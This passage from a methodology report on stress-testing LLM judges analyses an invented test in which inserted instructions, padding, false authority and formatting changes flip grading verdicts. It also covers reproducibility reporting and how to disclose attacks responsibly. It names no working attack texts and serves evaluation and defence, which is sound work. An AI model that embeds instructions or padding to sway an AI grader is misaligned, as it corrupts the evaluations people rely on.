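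| Formatting | 8 | 9 | 85.2% | 85.6% | −0.4 | −3.6 to 2.8 | Stays within it |
| All pairs | 120 | 30 | 85.0% | 76.0% | 9.0 | 6.7 to 11.3 | Exceeds it |

In the last column, a category exceeds the margin if its whole paired interval lies above 5 points, and is within the margin if the whole interval lies below 5. If the interval contains 5, the result is inconclusive.

### Reading the rows

Inserted instructions reversed 62 of the judge's 212 correct verdicts, or 29%. Even the low end of the interval is more than three times the margin, so testing more pairs would not change the conclusion. A developer would have to fix this weakness or avoid using the judge on text written by people who might exploit it.

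Padding also makes the judge worse (exact p = 0.0005). The drop is probably more than 5 points, but the test doesn't prove it because the interval starts at 4.1. If the true drop is 8.8 points, a new test would need a little over 600 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the drop exceeds the 5-point margin.

For false authority, two standard methods lead to different conclusions about whether there is any drop. The interval starts at 0.2 points, so it just excludes zero, but McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level.

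The methods disagree because there are only 29 flips. The interval assumes the drop can take any value and follows a bell curve. The exact test counts whole flips, so only certain p-values are possible. A split of 20 to 9 gives 0.061, and the next more uneven split, 21 to 8, gives 0.024. Keeping false alarms at or below 5% therefore requires a split of at least 21 to 8, which makes the test's actual false alarm rate 2.4% with 29 flips. The exact test is too cautious here, and the interval is slightly too confident. One more harmful flip, with the nine in the other direction unchanged, would have lowered p to 0.043.

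A tester who chooses between two methods after seeing the results can report whichever answer they prefer. It is better to name the deciding method in advance and publish the figures from both.

The measured drop of 4.4 points is below the 5-point margin, but the true drop could be as large as 8.6. If the true drop is 4.4, about 470 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but showing that it is less than 5 would take about 20,000. Few testers could collect that many, so they may have to leave the result unresolved. In that case, a developer who requires evidence that a judge stays within the margin should treat this category as a failure.

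The drop is not significant by the exact test for either formatting or false authority, but only formatting has an interval that ends below the margin. The judge still changed its verdict on 17 pairs (6.8%) under formatting. A second clean run would show whether it changes that many on identical input.

The table makes four comparisons with the margin, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. A Bonferroni correction for four intervals replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.50. The interval for padding then runs from 2.8 to 14.8 points and the interval for formatting from −4.5 to 3.7, and all four conclusions stay the same.

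### What the 9-point average hides

A complete report gives the drop for each type of adversarial input as well as the overall drop. The overall drop of 9 points shows that the judge exceeds the margin, but it doesn't show that inserted instructions account for 58 of the net 90 verdicts lost, or that formatting does no measurable harm.

The average also depends on the mix of attacks the tester chose. With the same four drops, a test with 70% formatting changes and 10% of each other type would give an average drop of 3.4 points. If inserted instructions made up the 70% instead, the average drop would be 17.5 points.

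Fixing the worst problem could hide the next one. Suppose the developer adds a defence that stops inserted instructions from changing any verdicts. The overall drop in accuracy would shrink to 3.2 points, with a one-sided upper limit of 4.7, so the judge would pass if the overall margin were 5 points. Padding would still lower accuracy by 8.8 points, and an attacker who knew this would use padding every time.

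The table doesn't support a full ranking of the attacks, though. Padding's measured drop is 4.4 points larger than false authority's, but that gap has an interval of about ±6.3 points. The two attacks also used different pairs. Clean accuracy was similar in both groups, which suggests the pairs were about equally hard to judge, but some could still have been easier to attack.

### What others need to repeat the test

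The results table should come with enough detail for someone else to run the same test. These are example entries for the invented report:

| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model name sent to the provider, the provider's name, and the dates of both runs |
| Prompt | Full text in an appendix; random answer order, the same in both runs; no shortening of answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 1,024 tokens of output, reasoning off, one run of each version |
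| Label source | One checkably correct answer per pair; two people relabelled 120 altered pairs without seeing the old labels |
| Attack set and budget | Four fixed types, one altered version per pair, no queries to the judge while writing them |
| Exclusions | 14 pairs left out of both runs because the alteration did not change the text |
| Unreadable verdicts | 2 in the clean run and 9 in the attacked run, all counted as errors |
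| Item-level results | A file with each pair's identifier, category, label and two verdicts |

A complete report identifies each judge by its exact model name and provider, because a brand name is not enough. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts, lists 25 judges with the exact model name sent to each provider. It also names the company that served each model, which was not always the company that trained it. DeepSeek V4 Flash appears twice, under different model names from two providers. Only some of the names include a date, so the date of access is worth giving too.

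A complete report gives the settings each judge actually ran with, because providers may not apply the ones a tester requests. *JudgeSense* marks the results of one judge that rejected an explicit temperature and ran at its provider's default. The released logs also record, for each call, whether the provider complied with a request to turn off reasoning. A tester who reports only the requested settings could mistake the effect of a difference in reasoning for an effect of the attack.

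A complete report of the prompt includes any changes the software makes to the text before it reaches the judge. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), twelve judges graded answers from 0 to 1 after the software had cut each answer to 300 characters. That may be harmless in an ordinary test, but in an attack test it would remove any misleading text after the cut, and the judge would look robust to an attack it never received.

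How the software reads the judge's reply can matter just as much. In the same study, the software took the first number in the reply and limited it to the range from 0 to 1. If a judge wrote that an answer had 3 mistakes and deserved 0.1, the software would take the 3 and record a perfect score. The prompt told judges to write only the score, but an attack might make a judge ignore that.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gave any judge reply without a number a neutral score of 0.5 and kept it in the data. Fixing this rule in advance prevents selective deletion, but the rule could falsely inflate scores under attack. If a bad answer scores 0.1 on clean input and the attack makes the judge's reply unreadable, the recorded score rises by 0.4. The first runs did not count such failures, so the researchers had to score everything again to find out how many there were. A tester can avoid rescoring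 by saving every raw reply.

Item-level results let readers check the statistics. The two accuracies for false authority, 84.0% and 79.6%, could come from 11 harmful flips and no lucky ones (p = 0.001) or from 51 harmful and 40 lucky ones (p of about 0.3). Soumik released the results for each comparison under all nine judging procedures in his study, along with the code and 375 test pairs, so others can try a different statistical test without paying to run the judges again.

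If item-level results cannot be shared, for example because the texts are confidential, the report needs at least the two flip counts for each category. These are enough to calculate the paired interval and McNemar's test, provided that each item appears only once.

### How this compares with existing checklists

Fiedler ends his study of judge errors with a seven-point checklist for reports that use a judge to estimate how accurate a model is. In brief, a report should:

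1. state whether the results are raw or corrected, and name the correction
2. separate estimates for one model from comparisons between models
3. describe the calibration set and say whether the models share it
4. give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they cover
5. report the judge's error rates and Youden's J, with intervals
6. report the difference in J when comparing models
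7. weaken the claim when these diagnostics look bad

Much of this also applies to a test of degradation. The fourth point is especially useful because a reader of the invented report needs to know that its intervals account for the choice of pairs but not for new wordings of the attacks. Under the seventh point, a tester with weak evidence should make a weaker claim, such as calling false authority "unresolved", instead of switching to the method with the most favourable estimate.

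The checklist has no entries for the judge's version, the prompt or unreadable verdicts. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) fill most of these gaps with 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. They ask for the model's version, size, settings and access date, the structure of the prompt, the cost, and results that are not averaged together. They also ask which models and prompts the tester tried before choosing the final setup. In an attack test, the answer would show whether the tester tried five prompts and published only the one that made the judge look most robust.

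None of the 45 questions is about deliberate attacks. The closest are about known risks in the judge's environment and whether the test set includes hard cases. Testers therefore have to add the attack set, the budget and the paired results.

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google advises teams to check whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, compare its verdicts with those of human experts using measures that correct for chance, and use several judges instead of one.

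Repeated scoring provides the baseline that the formatting row lacks. Google suggests that large swings in score between runs indicate an ambiguous rubric, but consistent scores are not evidence that a judge resists attack.

Google recommends chance correction because a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are good. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, found this leniency in tests of 14 models on feedback about 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but were very bad at catching incorrect feedback. Norman and colleagues likewise conclude from about 541,000 judgments that plain agreement overstates how well judges tell outputs apart.

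A common chance-corrected measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, no matter how often it agrees with people. In the invented pairwise test, chance agreement is 50% if the better answer comes first half the time. In that case, inserted instructions lower kappa from 0.70 to 0.23.

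For judges that grade single outputs, kappa changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. A judge that makes 10% errors of each kind has a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced set, but only 0.59 if 90% of the outputs are good. Youden's J is 0.80 in both cases. If the clean and attacked sets contain different shares of bad outputs, kappa could fall even though the judge is no worse, so Fiedler's two error rates and J are safer for comparing the sets.

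The third part of Google's advice needs the most care in an attack test. Lagonsin reports that Google sees agreement between at least two models as a way to detect deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. If an attack fools both models on the same items, they will keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Somebody still has to compare the panel's verdicts with reliable labels on attacked items.

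Google also suggests using separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. This might reduce the effect of padding or formatting, but it is less likely to stop an inserted instruction, because every judge would receive it. A report on such a system would need to include each judge's prompt and the rule for combining the scores.

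Lagonsin's account of the guidance covers ordinary biases but not tests with deliberately altered text. A team could follow all three parts and still not know how far its judge degrades under attack.

### Publishing results without publishing working attacks

Repeating the test exactly requires the altered texts, but publishing them can also help people cheat the judge. The risk is greatest for short attacks that work on many items, because people can copy them into an exam answer or a paper under review. Three 2026 studies of attacks on AI systems handled this problem in different ways.

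| Study | Public | Available on request | Notice to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | Attack categories | Full material, for researchers | None, because the methods were already known |
| *REPRO* | Code, starting prompts, judge settings, some results, one full example | Discovered attacks, for vendors of the tested models | Attacks on request; advance notice planned for new kinds of attack |
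| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Overall success rates | Detector and attack generator, for vetted researchers | Before release of the dataset, with time to fix the problem |

*ADVERSA* (2026), which tested how well models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the general strategies that worked but leaves out the exact wording. It argues that precise templates would help attackers more than researchers. This approach suits the invented report, since all four of its attack types are well known.

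The paper's reason for not notifying vendors is less convincing for a test of judges, because a type of attack may be public knowledge while its effect on a particular judge is not. A company whose judge loses 23 points of accuracy would probably want to know before the result is published, and telling it takes little effort.

*REPRO* (2026) releases its program for finding attacks automatically, but not the full collection of attacks the program found. This stops people from copying the attacks, but someone with enough computing power could use the program to find new ones. *REPRO* calls this policy an ongoing judgment and invites comments. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which covers hidden instructions that activate only under certain conditions, is more cautious and restricts access to its attack generator as well.

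Waiting for a fix makes the most sense when a company runs the judge and can update it for everyone. It helps less with downloadable models, because the developer cannot change copies that people already have. Withholding the exact texts may be the only protection for those users.

*ADVERSA* and *REPRO* both offer material on request, but the requests go to an author, who may change jobs or stop replying. Depositing the material with a university archive or a government institute would make access more reliable, and either institution could check who is asking.

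Withholding attacks makes results harder to check. Li, Wu and Liu could reuse Zhao and colleagues' ten empty answers, so readers can see that the two teams got incompatible results for the same judge. But a public attack is less useful as a test once developers have trained their judges on it. A tester can publish a few harmless examples of each type and keep the rest for future tests.

Most of the item-level file can be public even if the attacks are withheld, because identifiers, categories, labels and verdicts reveal nothing about an attack's wording. The judge's written explanations may quote the altered text, so the tester should check them or leave them out. The file can also include a cryptographic hash of each altered text, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. A researcher who later obtains the attacks can recalculate the hashes to confirm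 that the tester used the same texts.
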